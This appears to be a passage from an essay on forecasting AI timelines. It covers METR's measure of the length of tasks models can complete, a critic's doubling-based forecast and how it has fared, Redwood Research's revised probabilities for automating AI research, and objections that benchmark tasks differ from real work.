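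Forecasts based on measured performance start with a clearer quantity. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long tasks take skilled people and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. One of Harth's critics used this approach in the discussion under *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*. He put the length for realistic software tasks at perhaps 30 minutes in early 2025, and thought that things would start to get strange at about 64 hours. That increase requires seven doublings, which would take 2.3 years at four months each or 3.5 years at six months each.

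By December 2026, about 22 months later, those rates imply tasks of about 23 hours and 6 hours respectively. The leading models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the forecast has done reasonably well. Everyone would also recognise if it failed, and the critic had said in advance that he would expect AGI much later if progress stopped at two hours.

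Forecasters can also use measured performance to revise their estimates by a definite amount. After GPT-5 came out, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. Its estimate for the start of 2033 fell from 50% to 45%. One reason was doubt that models would become reliable enough at tasks that take a person a month.

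These forecasts still depend on whether the tests resemble real work. Ruthenis objected that METR's tasks had unusually few of the complications of a real job. Harth doubted that the length of tasks models can complete would keep doubling at a fixed rate. He expected models to add one reliable step of reasoning every so many months, which would make progress linear rather than exponential. Software tasks also barely test whether a model can find something worth saying, so they can't replace a good test of writing.
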